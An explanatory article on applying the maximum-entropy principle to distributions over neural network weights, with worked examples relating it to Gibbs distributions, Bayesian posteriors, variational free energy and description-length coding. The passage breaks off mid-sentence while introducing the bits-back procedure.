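# Maximum entropy over neural network weights: regularisation, generalisation and calibration

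## What is weight entropy, and what does the maximum-entropy principle say?

Weight entropy measures how widely a probability distribution over a neural network's weights is spread. Ordinary training produces one fixed set of weights, but some methods, many of them from Bayesian statistics, produce a distribution from which a user can draw any number of networks. Those methods need a rule for how wide to make the distribution. One such rule is the maximum-entropy principle, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced in 1957: of all the distributions that agree with what you know, choose the most spread-out. Applying it to a neural network means adding a term that rewards entropy to the training loss. The hope is that the resulting networks will do better on new data and give confidence estimates people can trust.

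### From one network to many

A neural network is a function that turns an input x, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label. What it computes depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights, which one can write together as a single vector w. Training compares the network's outputs with n known examples (x_i, y_i) and adjusts w to lower the training loss, the average penalty per example:

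L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_w(x_i), y_i)

Here f_w is the network with weights w, and ℓ is the penalty for one answer, for instance the squared error.

Many different weight vectors can reach nearly the same training loss. Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ was zero in every training example. The data can determine w₁ but not w₂. The loss is the same at w₂ = 0, w₂ = 5 and w₂ = −1,000, but these three networks give very different outputs for an input with x₂ = 1. Large networks have many directions in weight space along which the training loss barely changes. De Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*, call the networks that fit the training data acceptably the "consistent" hypotheses. They argue that standard methods sample only a restricted part of this set, because small random starting weights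 and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) keep the search among small weights.

A weight distribution q(w) covers many of these candidates at once by giving a probability density to every weight vector. To make a prediction, one draws several weight vectors from q, runs each network on the input and averages the outputs. If three draws give probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25 that an image shows a cat, the averaged prediction is 0.70. The disagreement among the three reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which network is right rather than from noise in the data that further observation would not remove.

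In principle q could have any shape, but the usual simple choice is the mean-field Gaussian, in which every weight is an independent Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation. De Mathelin and colleagues take the means from a trained network and learn only the standard deviations, so that the sampled weights stay centred on a network that works.

### Putting a number on spread

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published his measure of uncertainty in 1948. For a quantity with a finite number of possible values, the entropy is

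H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A coin that always lands heads has entropy 0, a fair coin has log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, and a fair die has log 6 ≈ 1.792 nats. For a given number of outcomes, entropy is largest when all outcomes are equally likely.

Weights vary continuously, so an integral replaces the sum, and the result is the differential entropy:

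H(q) = −∫ q(w) log q(w) dw

Weight entropy is a differential entropy, so unlike discrete entropy it can be negative. For example, a uniform distribution over an interval of length a has differential entropy log a, which is negative when a is less than 1. Weight entropy also depends on the coordinates used for the weights.

The Gaussian case is worth working through, since most practical methods use it. For a single weight with mean m and standard deviation s,

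−log q(w) = ½ log(2πs²) + (w − m)²/(2s²)

The average of (w − m)² under q is s² by definition, so the last term averages to ½, and therefore

H = ½ log(2πs²) + ½ = ½ log(2πe s²) ≈ 1.419 + log s

The mean doesn't affect the entropy, since moving a bell curve sideways doesn't change its spread. Doubling s multiplies s² by 4 and so adds ½ log 4 = log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, whatever s was before, so going from 0.001 to 0.002 adds as much entropy as going from 1 to 2.

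The entropies of independent weights add up, so doubling every standard deviation in a network with a million weights raises the weight entropy by about 693,000 nats. De Mathelin and colleagues prove that, whether the noise on the weights is Gaussian or uniform, the weight entropy equals a constant plus a multiple of Σ log φ_k², where φ_k is the width for weight k. Computing it takes one pass over the widths and doesn't require running the network.

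A closely related quantity compares two distributions. The KL divergence, or relative entropy, of q from p is

KL(q‖p) = ∫ q(w) log [q(w)/p(w)] dw

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) between two weight distributions q and p is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping q and p generally changes its value. In Bayesian work, p is usually the prior, the weight distribution assumed before seeing data. If the prior is uniform over a region of volume V and q stays inside that region, the divergence equals log V − H(q), so raising the entropy of q is equivalent to lowering its divergence from the uniform prior.

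### Jaynes's principle and a loaded die

According to Holmes in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Jaynes came across Shannon's work in the Princeton library as a graduate student in statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of heat and matter from vast numbers of particles. His 1957 paper showed that the thermodynamic entropy of Boltzmann and Gibbs rests on the same logic as Shannon's entropy, and proposed maximising entropy subject to constraints as a general method of inference.

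Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, restricts the maximum-entropy method to testable information, meaning claims that one can check against any proposed probability distribution. "The average is 4.5" is testable, but "Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the value might be large" is not. Given testable information, one assigns the highest-entropy distribution that agrees with it, because that distribution "assumes the least" about everything else.

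His own example, from lectures at Brandeis in 1962, is a die that has been thrown many times. We are told only that the average number of spots was 4.5, where a fair die would give 3.5, and we must assign a probability to each face on the next throw. The average alone does not determine these probabilities, since infinitely many distributions over six faces have a mean of 4.5.

To find the one with the highest entropy, add a multiplier for each constraint (the probabilities sum to one, the mean is 4.5) and set the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero. That gives −log p(x) − 1 + α + λx = 0, so the solution must have the form

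p(x) = exp(λx)/Z

where Z is the sum of exp(λx) over the six faces, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Only λ remains to find. Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* solves for it numerically and gets λ ≈ 0.371. Each face is then about 1.45 times as probable as the face one spot lower. The table sets the result beside two other distributions that also have a mean of exactly 4.5.

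| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 3 to 6, equally | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 1.614 |

In this sense, the maximum-entropy answer is the least committal. Adopting the second row means assuming that a 1 or a 2 can never come up, which the reported average does not support. The maximum-entropy row shifts probability towards the high faces just enough to give the right mean, and it rules out no face. If the reported average had been 3.5, λ would have been zero and the answer would have been a fair die.

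Jaynes backs this up with a counting argument that doesn't rely on intuition about what counts as an assumption. For large M, the number of possible sequences of M throws that produce frequencies with entropy H is larger than the number that produce frequencies with a lower entropy H′, by a factor that grows as exp{M(H − H′)}. The entropies in the last two rows of the table differ by 0.227 nats, so over 1,000 throws the maximum-entropy frequencies can arise in more than 10^90 times as many ways as the 3-to-6 frequencies.

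Jaynes doesn't claim to have proved that a real die will behave this way. A second observer who knows that the maker hid a lead weight under the 1 would expect many sixes, few ones and roughly equal numbers of the other four faces. That distribution has lower entropy and is a better prediction. Jaynes claims that if the information used includes every constraint actually at work, the maximum-entropy frequencies are by far the most likely to appear. If they don't appear, some constraint is missing. He points to physics around 1900, when the same procedure gave wrong heat capacities for real materials because it left out the constraint that energy comes in discrete levels.

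For a neural network, the average training loss plays the part of the average number of spots. De Mathelin and colleagues put the rule this way: of two weight distributions with the same average loss on the training data, the user should select the one with the larger entropy. In practice one minimises a single objective,

E[L(w)] − T·H(q)

where E is the average over draws from q, and the temperature T sets how much extra loss a nat of entropy is worth. At T = 0.001, doubling the width of one Gaussian weight pays off if it raises the average loss by less than about 0.0007. With no restriction on the shape of q, the solution has the same exponential form as the die, with probability falling as the loss rises (the Gibbs distribution). The lead weight has its counterpart too. The training loss is the only information in this objective, so if a researcher knows something else about the task,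 such as that the right answer never jumps abruptly between neighbouring inputs, that knowledge has to enter as a further constraint. Otherwise the maximum-entropy distribution will happily include networks that violate it.

### Four quantities that share a name

In the literature on neural networks, "entropy" has at least four meanings, so two papers that both report "higher entropy" may have measured unrelated quantities.

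Weight entropy, H(q), is a property of a distribution q over whole networks. It has no useful value for a single trained network, because as a Gaussian narrows to a point, its standard deviation s goes to zero and the log s term in its entropy goes to minus infinity.

Boltzmann entropy is the logarithm of a volume. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) uses the volume of weight space in which networks have a particular training loss or a particular accuracy, and *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to more machine-learning tasks. The architecture, data and loss determine this volume, so there is no q to choose, but the weights must be limited to a bounded range because the volume could otherwise be infinite. Only differences between these entropies are meaningful, because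 a change of units adds the same constant to each.

If q is uniform over a region of weight space, its entropy H(q) is the log of that region's volume. Suppose the loss near its minimum is a·w² for a single weight w. The loss then stays below a threshold ε over an interval of width 2√(ε/a). If the curvature is a hundred times smaller, the interval is ten times as wide, and a uniform distribution over it has log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats more entropy.

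Output entropy is the entropy of a network's prediction on a given input. A classifier that gives an image 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog" has an output entropy of 0.325 nats on that image; with 0.5 for each, the entropy would be 0.693 nats. A single fixed network can have high output entropy on every input, and a very wide q can produce networks that all make the same confident prediction, as happens with the toy network on any input where x₂ is zero.

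Engineers who compress networks use histogram entropy. They round a network's weights to a small set of values and count how often each value occurs. Four equally common values need 2 bits per weight. If one value accounts for 70% of the weights and the other three for 10% each, the entropy falls to about 1.36 bits and the file can be made smaller, so compression aims for low entropy. Shuffling all the weights at random would not change the histogram entropy, but it would ruin the network's predictions.

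Weight entropy and Boltzmann entropy are the subject here.

### Judging a network's answers

Generalisation is performance on new data from the same source as the training data. Researchers usually estimate it on a test set not used in training. A network that has memorised its training examples can have a training loss near zero and still generalise badly.

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it is right on about 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence. Calibration is usually summarised by the expected calibration error (ECE). This is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

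The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true answer. Lower is better. NLL penalises confident mistakes heavily. Giving the true answer a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6 nats, compared with 0.7 for a probability of 0.5.

A two-class example shows how these measures come apart:

- A classifier states 90% confidence on each of 100 images and gets 70 right: accuracy 70%, ECE 0.20, NLL 0.76.
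- The same classifier, stating 70% each time, makes the same 30 mistakes: accuracy 70%, ECE 0, NLL 0.61.

The overconfident version is right far more often than a model that answers 50–50 every time, but its NLL is worse than that model's 0.69. ECE, by contrast, can be perfect for a useless model. If half of all images show cats, a model that ignores its input and always gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 has an ECE of zero.

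Both scores usually come from test data that resemble the training data, so good scores are weak evidence of how well a model handles out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a source that the training data did not cover. De Mathelin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose training images cannot include every kind of weather, place and blocked camera that it will meet. In a small regression problem, they compare four methods that give almost the same uncertainty within the range of the training data, and so have similar NLL on held-out examples, but very different uncertainty outside that range.

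## Which weight distribution does the principle pick?

The maximum-entropy calculation for weights is nearly the same as for a die, with the training loss L(w) in place of the number of spots. The result is a density over a space that may have millions of dimensions, rather than a list of six probabilities.

### From the constraint to the Gibbs distribution

Choose a target ε for the average loss. Among all weight distributions with E[L] = ε, we want the one with the largest entropy. Attach a multiplier β to the loss constraint and a multiplier α to the requirement that q integrates to one:

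J(q) = −∫ q log q dw − β(∫ q L dw − ε) − α(∫ q dw − 1)

Now vary the density at a single point w and set the derivative to zero:

−log q(w) − 1 − βL(w) − α = 0

So q(w) is proportional to exp(−βL(w)). Writing T for 1/β gives the Gibbs distribution:

q(w) = exp(−L(w)/T)/Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−L(w)/T) dw

If one network's loss is T higher than another's, its density is lower by a factor of e ≈ 2.72. Networks with equal loss get equal density, however different their weights. Entropy is a concave function of q and both constraints are linear, so this kind of problem has only one solution, as Meilă explains in *Maximum Entropy Models*.

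A second route needs no calculus and also gives the value of the minimum. Let g be the Gibbs distribution at temperature T. Substituting log g(w) = −L(w)/T − log Z into the definition of the KL divergence gives, for any q at all,

E[L] − T·H(q) = −T log Z + T·KL(q‖g)

The divergence is smallest, at zero, when q = g. So g minimises E[L] − T·H, and the minimum is −T log Z, which physicists call the free energy. The identity also shows why the constrained and penalised problems have the same answer. If some q has the same average loss as g, its objective can't be lower than g's, so its entropy can't be higher.

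The remaining step is to choose T so that the average loss E[L] equals ε. The derivative of E[L] with respect to 1/T is minus the variance of the loss under g, so the average loss increases with T, and each attainable ε corresponds to one temperature.

All of this assumes that Z is finite. In the toy network whose second input was always zero, exp(−L/T) never dies away along w₂, so the integral diverges and one can widen q in that direction forever at no cost. The usual remedies are to confine the weights to a bounded region or to measure spread relative to a prior p₀, minimising E[L] + T·KL(q‖p₀). The same steps then give

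q(w) = p₀(w) exp(−L(w)/T)/Z

where Z now includes p₀ in the integral.

### Two weights, worked through

Take a linear regression with two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the mean squared error as its loss. Suppose that over the training examples x₁² averages 4, x₂² averages 0.01, and the product x₁x₂ averages zero. Let u₁ and u₂ be the distances of the weights from their best-fitting values. The loss is then

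L = L_min + 4u₁² + 0.01u₂²

At T = 0.08 the Gibbs density is proportional to exp(−50u₁²)·exp(−0.125u₂²). A Gaussian with variance s² has density proportional to exp(−u²/2s²), so u₁ and u₂ are independent Gaussians. In general, the variance for each weight is T/(2a²), where a² is the mean square of its feature.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared feature, a² | 4 | 0.01 |
| Weight variance, T/(2a²) | 0.01 | 4 |
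| Standard deviation | 0.1 | 2 |
| Average excess loss, a² × variance | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Entropy (nats) | −0.884 | 2.112 |

The second input is typically twenty times smaller than the first, so its weight can vary over a range twenty times as wide. Each weight adds T/2 = 0.04 to the average loss. This is the equipartition rule from physics, by which every quadratic term in the energy of a system in thermal equilibrium has the same average value.

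Maximum entropy requires the two weights to contribute equally to the excess loss. The entropy here increases with the product of the two variances, which is proportional to the product of the two excess losses, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. If both weights instead have the same variance, with the same total excess loss of 0.08, that variance is 0.08/4.01 ≈ 0.01995 and the total entropy is −1.08 nats, against 1.23 for the Gibbs distribution. The two distributions fit the data equally well on average, but the equal-variance one has 2.3 nats less entropy. By the identity above, its objective is therefore 0.08 × 2.3 ≈ 0.18 above the minimum.

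De Mathelin and colleagues prove the general version for linear regression. They write the variance as λ/a², where λ is T/2 because their penalty omits the factor of ½ in front of log s². They note that the problem amounts to maximising the volume of an ellipsoid under a limit on the average loss. If the features were correlated, the ellipsoid would be tilted, and a distribution with independent weights could no longer match the Gibbs distribution exactly.

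A prior changes the variances of the two weights by very different amounts. With a Gaussian prior of variance 1 on each, inverse variances add, so the first weight's variance goes from 0.01 to 1/101 ≈ 0.0099 and the second's from 4 to 1/1.25 = 0.8. The training data constrained w₂ much less than w₁, so the prior mostly determines the variance of w₂.

### Why most draws are not near the minimum

The Gibbs density is highest at the weights with the lowest loss, yet a draw for a large network almost never lands near them, because there is so little room there. Let Ω(l) be the volume of weight space per unit of loss at loss l, so that S(l) = log Ω(l) is the Boltzmann entropy at that loss. The probability of drawing a network with loss near l is the volume times the density, which is proportional to

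Ω(l) exp(−l/T) = exp(S(l) − l/T)

The distribution therefore concentrates at the loss l where the log volume S minus l/T is largest. There the slope of S is 1/T, so a small increase in loss raises S by just enough to offset the increase in l/T.

The sharpness of the peak depends on the number of weights. If the loss is quadratic in d weights, the volume of weight space with excess loss below l grows as l^(d/2). With a million weights, doubling the excess loss multiplies the volume by about 10^150,000. The average excess loss is dT/2, with a standard deviation of T√(d/2). At T = 10⁻⁶ that is 0.5 ± 0.0007, so practically every draw has almost the same loss, well above the minimum. The two-weight regression is too small for this to happen. Its excess loss follows an exponential distribution with mean 0.08, so the most likely value is zero.

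In large networks, the same concentration puts almost all the probability in a thin shell where the density hardly varies, so the weight entropy H(q) is close to the Boltzmann entropy, the logarithm of the volume. In the quadratic case, H(q) exceeds the log of the volume inside the average excess loss by about ½ log(πd), or 7.5 nats for a million weights. By comparison, widening the distribution of every weight by a tenth of a percent would add about 1,000 nats to both. Saying that good networks occupy a large volume is therefore nearly the same as saying that a Gibbs distribution over them has high weight entropy. This breaks down when q is restricted. For example, a mean-field Gaussian centred on one trained network may cover only a small fraction of the available volume, and its entropy will be correspondingly lower.

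### When the answer is Bayes's posterior

Suppose the network outputs probabilities and L is the mean negative log-likelihood. Then exp(−nL(w)) is the likelihood, the probability that the network with weights w gives to all n training answers together. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales, so the posterior is p₀(w) exp(−nL(w))/Z, which is the Gibbs distribution at T = 1/n. With 50,000 training examples, T is 0.00002. Multiplying the whole objective by n turns it into the variational free energy, the negative of the ELBO.

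With squared error, the temperature also depends on the noise. If the noise on each answer is Gaussian with variance σ², the negative log-likelihood is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. The posterior is the Gibbs distribution for mean squared error at T = 2σ²/n. In the two-weight regression, T = 0.08 gives the exact posterior for 25 examples with a noise variance of 1, if the prior is flat.

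So far this only shows that two formulas match. In *Updating Probabilities*, Caticha and Giffin (2006) argue for the stronger claim that Bayes's rule is a special case of choosing the distribution with the least relative entropy from the prior, a result they credit to Williams in 1980. Their argument derives Bayes's rule, the step of adopting the old conditional probabilities as one's new beliefs once the data are in. They distinguish this from Bayes's theorem, which is an identity about conditional probabilities and doesn't involve updating beliefs.

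The starting point is the joint distribution over parameters and possible data before any data are observed. Observing the data imposes the constraint that all the probability must be on the outcome that occurred. Minimising the KL divergence from the original joint distribution under that constraint leaves the conditional distribution of the parameters given that outcome unchanged.

Suppose network A gives an image a 0.9 probability of being a cat, network B gives it 0.5, and the prior gives each network probability 0.5. The joint probabilities are 0.45 for A and cat, 0.05 for A and not-cat, and 0.25 for each of the two B cases. If the label is "cat", the constraint removes the not-cat cases but doesn't restrict the ratio of 0.45 to 0.25, so minimum relative entropy keeps that ratio. The posterior probability of A is 0.45/0.70 ≈ 0.64, the same value Bayes's rule gives.

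The argument matters for networks because it constrains the observed data instead of the average loss, and this fixes the temperature at T = 1/n. Constraining the average loss gives a Gibbs distribution whose T depends on the target chosen for that loss. The two distributions agree only if the target equals the average loss of the Bayesian posterior.

Philosophers have disputed the general principle in cases where the constraint is not a plain observation. Bas van Fraassen's reply to Williams, *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, describes a lost soldier, Judy Benjamin, who thinks she is equally likely to be in Red or Blue territory, and equally likely to be in either half of Red if she is there. A radio message tells her that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in one particular half. Intuitively, the message is no evidence about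 whether she is in Red territory. But minimising relative entropy lowers the probability of Red from 0.5 to about 0.47, because the uneven split inside Red adds less to the relative entropy when Red is less likely.

Williamson (2009), in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, holds that when maximum entropy and Bayesian conditionalisation disagree, the disagreement counts against conditionalisation rather than maximum entropy. An average-loss constraint is not a plain observation, so a Bayesian can accept Caticha and Giffin's derivation and still doubt that the principle justifies the weight distribution at temperatures other than 1/n.

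### Networks as a physical ensemble

The Gibbs distribution over networks came into machine learning from statistical mechanics. Levin, Tishby and Solla (1989), in *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks*, began with ordinary training, which minimises a sum of errors over independent examples. They required the weights that minimise this error to also maximise the likelihood. Because errors add across examples and probabilities multiply, the probability of an example must then fall exponentially with its error. Bayes's rule gives a Gibbs distribution over all networks with a fixed architecture. They used this distribution to predict how well a trained network would do on a new example and how its performance would improve with more data. A later version with the same title, Levin, Tishby and Solla (1990), applied the theory to choosing an architecture.

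*Maximum Entropy and Learning Theory* (Bilbro and Van den Bout, 1992) derived the same theory without the physics, by maximising entropy relative to a prior at a fixed average training error. The prior was there only to keep the search in a reasonable part of weight space, since ordinary training is not expected to produce weights around a million.

Bilbro and Van den Bout also proposed an unusual use for the maximum-entropy distribution, which was to forecast the results of training. If a network is trained many times, from random starting weights and on different samples, and each run stops when the training error reaches ε, the trained networks form a distribution whose exact shape depends on the training algorithm. They conjectured that the algorithm's details matter less than the model, the amount of data, the noise and the stopping error. If so, the maximum-entropy distribution should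 resemble the real one.

Bilbro and Van den Bout tested this on a competitive learning network, in which each example pulls the nearest of 20 neurons towards itself, so neurons gather where the data are dense. The error is the distance from an example to the nearest neuron. For networks trained on 40 samples to training errors of 0.01 and 0.02, the theory predicted errors of about 0.017 and 0.021 on the full data distribution. Halving the number of samples raised the predictions to 0.019 and 0.023. Across 5,000 training runs the predictions were qualitatively right, and results varied more with 20 samples than with 40. The problem had only one input dimension, and the two researchers said they had no experience with more than about 50 weights, so this is weak evidence that the weight distribution can predict how training affects a modern network.

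Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung extended the ensemble approach in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*. They found that when the training error varies smoothly with continuous weights, the error on new examples eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. Decades later, Martin and Mahoney (2017) argued in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* for returning to these methods to understand why deep networks generalise.

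### Constraining the averaged classifier

A different line of work put the constraint on predictions. Jaakkola, Meila and Jebara, in *Maximum entropy discrimination*, published in 1999, considered classifiers that give an example x a score f(x), whose sign is the predicted label, with y = +1 or −1 as the true label. They looked for the distribution over classifiers with the highest entropy, or the least KL divergence from a prior, subject to one constraint per training example:

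y·E[f(x)] ≥ γ

The averaged classifier has to be right by at least the margin γ on each example. Each example now has its own multiplier λ, and the solution is the prior times exp(Σ λ y f(x)), normalised. Only examples that meet their constraint with equality get a multiplier above zero, and these are usually few.

If f is linear and the prior on the weights is a standard Gaussian, the exponential factor shifts the Gaussian without changing its width. Its new mean is v = Σ λ y x, and its divergence from the prior is |v|²/2. Minimising the divergence therefore means finding the shortest v that classifies every example with margin γ. A support vector machine solves the same problem to find the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. When no boundary separates the classes, Jaakkola and colleagues put a prior on the margins too. That prior allows negative margins but penalises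 them, and their objective then differs from the standard support vector machine's by one extra logarithmic term.

The Gaussian keeps its full width because the constraint applies only to the average. Jebara and Jaakkola (2000) note in *Feature Selection and Dualities in Maximum Entropy Discrimination* that the constraint need not hold for any particular setting of the parameters. With one weight, one example with x = 1 and y = +1, a required margin of 1 and a standard Gaussian prior, the solution is a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The averaged classifier classifies the example correctly, but about 16% of the classifiers drawn from the distribution have a negative weight and misclassify it.

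*Gaussian Margin Machines* (Crammer, Mohri and Pereira, 2009) uses a stricter constraint, under which a classifier drawn at random must label each training example correctly with at least a chosen probability. If that probability is 95% in the one-weight case, the least-divergence Gaussian has mean 0.85 and standard deviation 0.52, so the distribution has to narrow. An average-loss constraint usually narrows it too. With squared error, any spread in the outputs on training inputs adds to the average loss. So "maximum entropy subject to fitting the data" picks out a distribution only once we specify whether the constraint applies to the averaged prediction, nearly every drawn network or the loss averaged over networks.

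### Who decides how much loss is acceptable?

Jaynes's die problem supplies the average, but the average loss of a weight distribution can't be measured before the distribution has been chosen. The lowest training loss can be observed, more or less, but ε has to be higher than that, and how much higher seems to be up to the user. In the two-weight regression, allowing an excess loss of 0.8 instead of 0.08 makes both variances ten times larger. A very low ε concentrates the distribution on the best-fitting weights, and a very high one leaves the prior unchanged.

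A bare loss constraint also leaves out the sample size. If one data set has 25 examples and another has 25,000, but both have the same mean squared features and the same minimum loss, the principle returns the same weight distribution for both at a given ε. A Bayesian posterior with the same noise variance would have weight variances a thousand times smaller for the larger data set. This seems to me the most serious form of the objection, since the number of examples is surely part of what we know about the data.

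One reply is to treat ε as a requirement the user sets instead of a value found from the data. De Mathelin and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of which networks count as consistent with the data depends on the user's assumptions. Someone who would only deploy models with at least 99% accuracy can accept every network that meets that threshold as a candidate. This is a coherent use of the principle, but the resulting spread reflects the user's tolerance as well as the evidence.

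The Bayesian answer is more demanding because it requires a likelihood, from which the average loss then follows. T is then 1/n, so the temperature depends on the sample size again. But the noise model still has to be chosen, and it affects the temperature. If the noise variance in the two-weight regression is 2 rather than 1, the right temperature for squared error is 0.16 rather than 0.08. The likelihoods and priors of large networks are chosen partly for convenience, so many practitioners don't trust the Bayesian answer enough to use it, and they run their models at temperatures below 1/n.

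For Bilbro and Van den Bout, ε is the error at which training stopped. They also show that the lowest attainable error isn't always the best target. In their example, a constant is estimated from a few noisy measurements, starting from a confident prior guess. If the guess is off by 3 and the noise variance is 1, predictions are best when training stops at a squared error of 3² − 1 = 8. Reducing the error further overtrains the model. However, using this formula requires already knowing how far the guess is from the true value.

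Maximum entropy discrimination doesn't avoid the choice either. Jebara and Jaakkola see an advantage in measuring both the penalty for violating a margin and the penalty for moving away from the prior as KL divergences, which puts them on a common scale. But the user still has to choose the prior on the margins, just as Crammer and colleagues have to choose the probability of a correct prediction.

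The principle determines how the spread is divided among the weights once the total is fixed. In the two-weight regression with a flat prior, w₂ has 400 times the variance of w₁ at every temperature, so a bad choice of ε makes the overall scale wrong but doesn't change the proportions. In real networks the loss is not quadratic, and raising T can change the shape of the distribution as well as its size, by bringing in regions of weight space that a colder distribution would hardly ever reach.

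## How is the entropy penalty related to the variational free energy?

The variational free energy is the objective that many Bayesian methods minimise to fit a weight distribution, and it already contains the entropy penalty. It adds the expected total negative log-likelihood to the KL divergence between q and the prior p₀:

F(q) = n·E[L(w)] + KL(q‖p₀)

Here L is the mean negative log-likelihood. If q can be any distribution, the exact posterior minimises F, a result that Khan (2025), in *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes*, credits to Zellner in 1988. In a real network, q has to come from a simple family, such as mean-field Gaussians, and minimising F gives the member of that family with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior.

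### Splitting the divergence

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio q(w)/p₀(w), and the logarithm of a ratio is a difference. So

KL(q‖p₀) = −H(q) + C(q, p₀), with C(q, p₀) = −E[log p₀(w)]

C is the cross-entropy of q with the prior, and it is large when q puts probability on weights to which the prior gives a low density. Dividing F by n gives

F(q)/n = E[L(w)] − (1/n)·H(q) + (1/n)·C(q, p₀)

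The variational free energy per training example is the maximum-entropy objective at T = 1/n plus a term proportional to the cross-entropy between q and the prior. Shifting the centre of q leaves its entropy unchanged but changes the cross-entropy, unless the prior is flat.

The cross-entropy is the average over q of a fixed function of the weights, −log p₀(w). The expected loss is also an average over q, so the two can be combined. Khan defines a single loss, the negative log of the likelihood times the prior, and writes the objective as the average of that loss minus H(q). In this form, variational Bayes is entropy maximisation with the prior included in the loss.

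### A prior that cancels out

With a uniform prior over a bounded region of volume V, the cross-entropy is log V for every q. This constant doesn't affect which q is best, so minimising the free energy gives the same q as minimising E[L] − T·H(q) at T = 1/n. De Mathelin and colleagues use this result to interpret their method as Bayesian. They also point out that the uniform prior follows from Jaynes's principle when you know nothing about the weights except the region they lie in.

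The entropy-penalised loss matches the variational free energy only if the training loss is proportional to a negative log-likelihood and q stays inside the region covered by the uniform prior. A Gaussian q has tails that extend past any boundary, so its divergence from a bounded uniform prior is infinite. In practice this hardly matters if the region is wide. For a weight centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, a boundary at ±10 is a hundred standard deviations away. Tuning T on validation data also breaks the match.

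The constant log V affects the value of the free energy. For a million weights, each between −10 and 10, it is about 3 million nats.

### One weight with a Gaussian prior

Most Bayesian neural networks use a Gaussian prior centred on zero, with the same standard deviation s₀ for every weight. If q gives a weight the mean m and standard deviation s, its divergence from this prior is

KL = log(s₀/s) + (s² + m²)/(2s₀²) − ½

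The table shows the case of m = 0 and s₀ = 1, in nats.

| s | Minus the entropy | Cross-entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.81 |
| 1 | −1.42 | 1.42 | 0 |
| 3 | −2.52 | 5.42 | 2.90 |

The entropy term alone would always favour a larger s. But the cross-entropy grows with s², and beyond s = 1 it grows faster than the entropy. The KL term therefore pushes narrow weight distributions wider and wide ones narrower, and is smallest when their width matches the prior's.

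For narrow weights, the KL divergence behaves almost exactly like an entropy penalty. Its slope with respect to s is −1/s + s/s₀², where the first term comes from the entropy and the second from the cross-entropy. At s = 0.1 and s₀ = 1, these terms are −10 and 0.1. The cross-entropy matters mainly for weights that the data don't constrain, where it keeps s from growing beyond s₀.

The divergence also contains a weight decay term, m²/(2s₀²), which penalises the square of the mean. This term shrinks quickly as the prior widens. For a mean of 2, it is 2 nats at s₀ = 1, 0.02 nats at s₀ = 10 and 0.0002 nats at s₀ = 100. The s²/(2s₀²) term shrinks in the same way, leaving the entropy penalty, −log s, plus log s₀, which is constant during training. In the limit of a very wide prior, minimising the KL term therefore favours higher entropy but does nothing to keep the means small.

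De Mathelin and colleagues call the loss of weight decay a side effect that people generally avoid. This doesn't arise in their method because it keeps the means fixed. They suspect that many researchers choose a narrow prior because it scores well on validation data from the same source as the training data, and that this leaves the weight distribution too narrow for unfamiliar inputs.

Shrinking q to a single point gives ordinary weight decay. The cross-entropy with the Gaussian prior becomes a penalty on squared weights, and the entropy becomes an infinite constant, which is dropped.

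### What it costs to send a network

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) reaches the same objective by minimising the length of a message. A sender knows the inputs and correct outputs of all the training cases and wants to transmit the outputs exactly to a receiver who knows only the inputs. She trains a network and sends its weights, followed by the network's errors, so the receiver can run the network and correct its answers. Weights that fit the data better reduce the number of bits needed to send the errors, but the weights themselves may take more bits to send. Rissanen's minimum description length principle is to choose the model with the shortest total message.

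The length of the message needed to send a value depends on a probability distribution that the sender and receiver agree on beforehand. A value with probability p takes −log p nats, and a nat is about 1.44 bits. If they agree on a Gaussian for the errors, the message length for the errors grows with their squares, which gives the usual squared-error loss. Agreeing on a Gaussian for the weights gives weight decay in the same way. Hinton and van Camp thought this scheme wasteful because it sends every weight at the same fine precision, even though some weights could be very imprecise without much effect on the network's predictions.

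So they added Gaussian noise to each weight and let training adjust the amount. The "bits-back" argument shows that a noisy weight takes fewer bits to send than a precise one, even though it has a variance as well as a mean.

Hinton and Zemel give the simplest case in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*. Suppose two codes for a message are equally good, and the sender also needs to transmit a stream of random bits. She lets the next random bit decide which code to use. If the receiver can work out that there was a choice, he can recover the bit from the code he received, so the sender saves one bit.

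With a whole network, the procedure goes like this:

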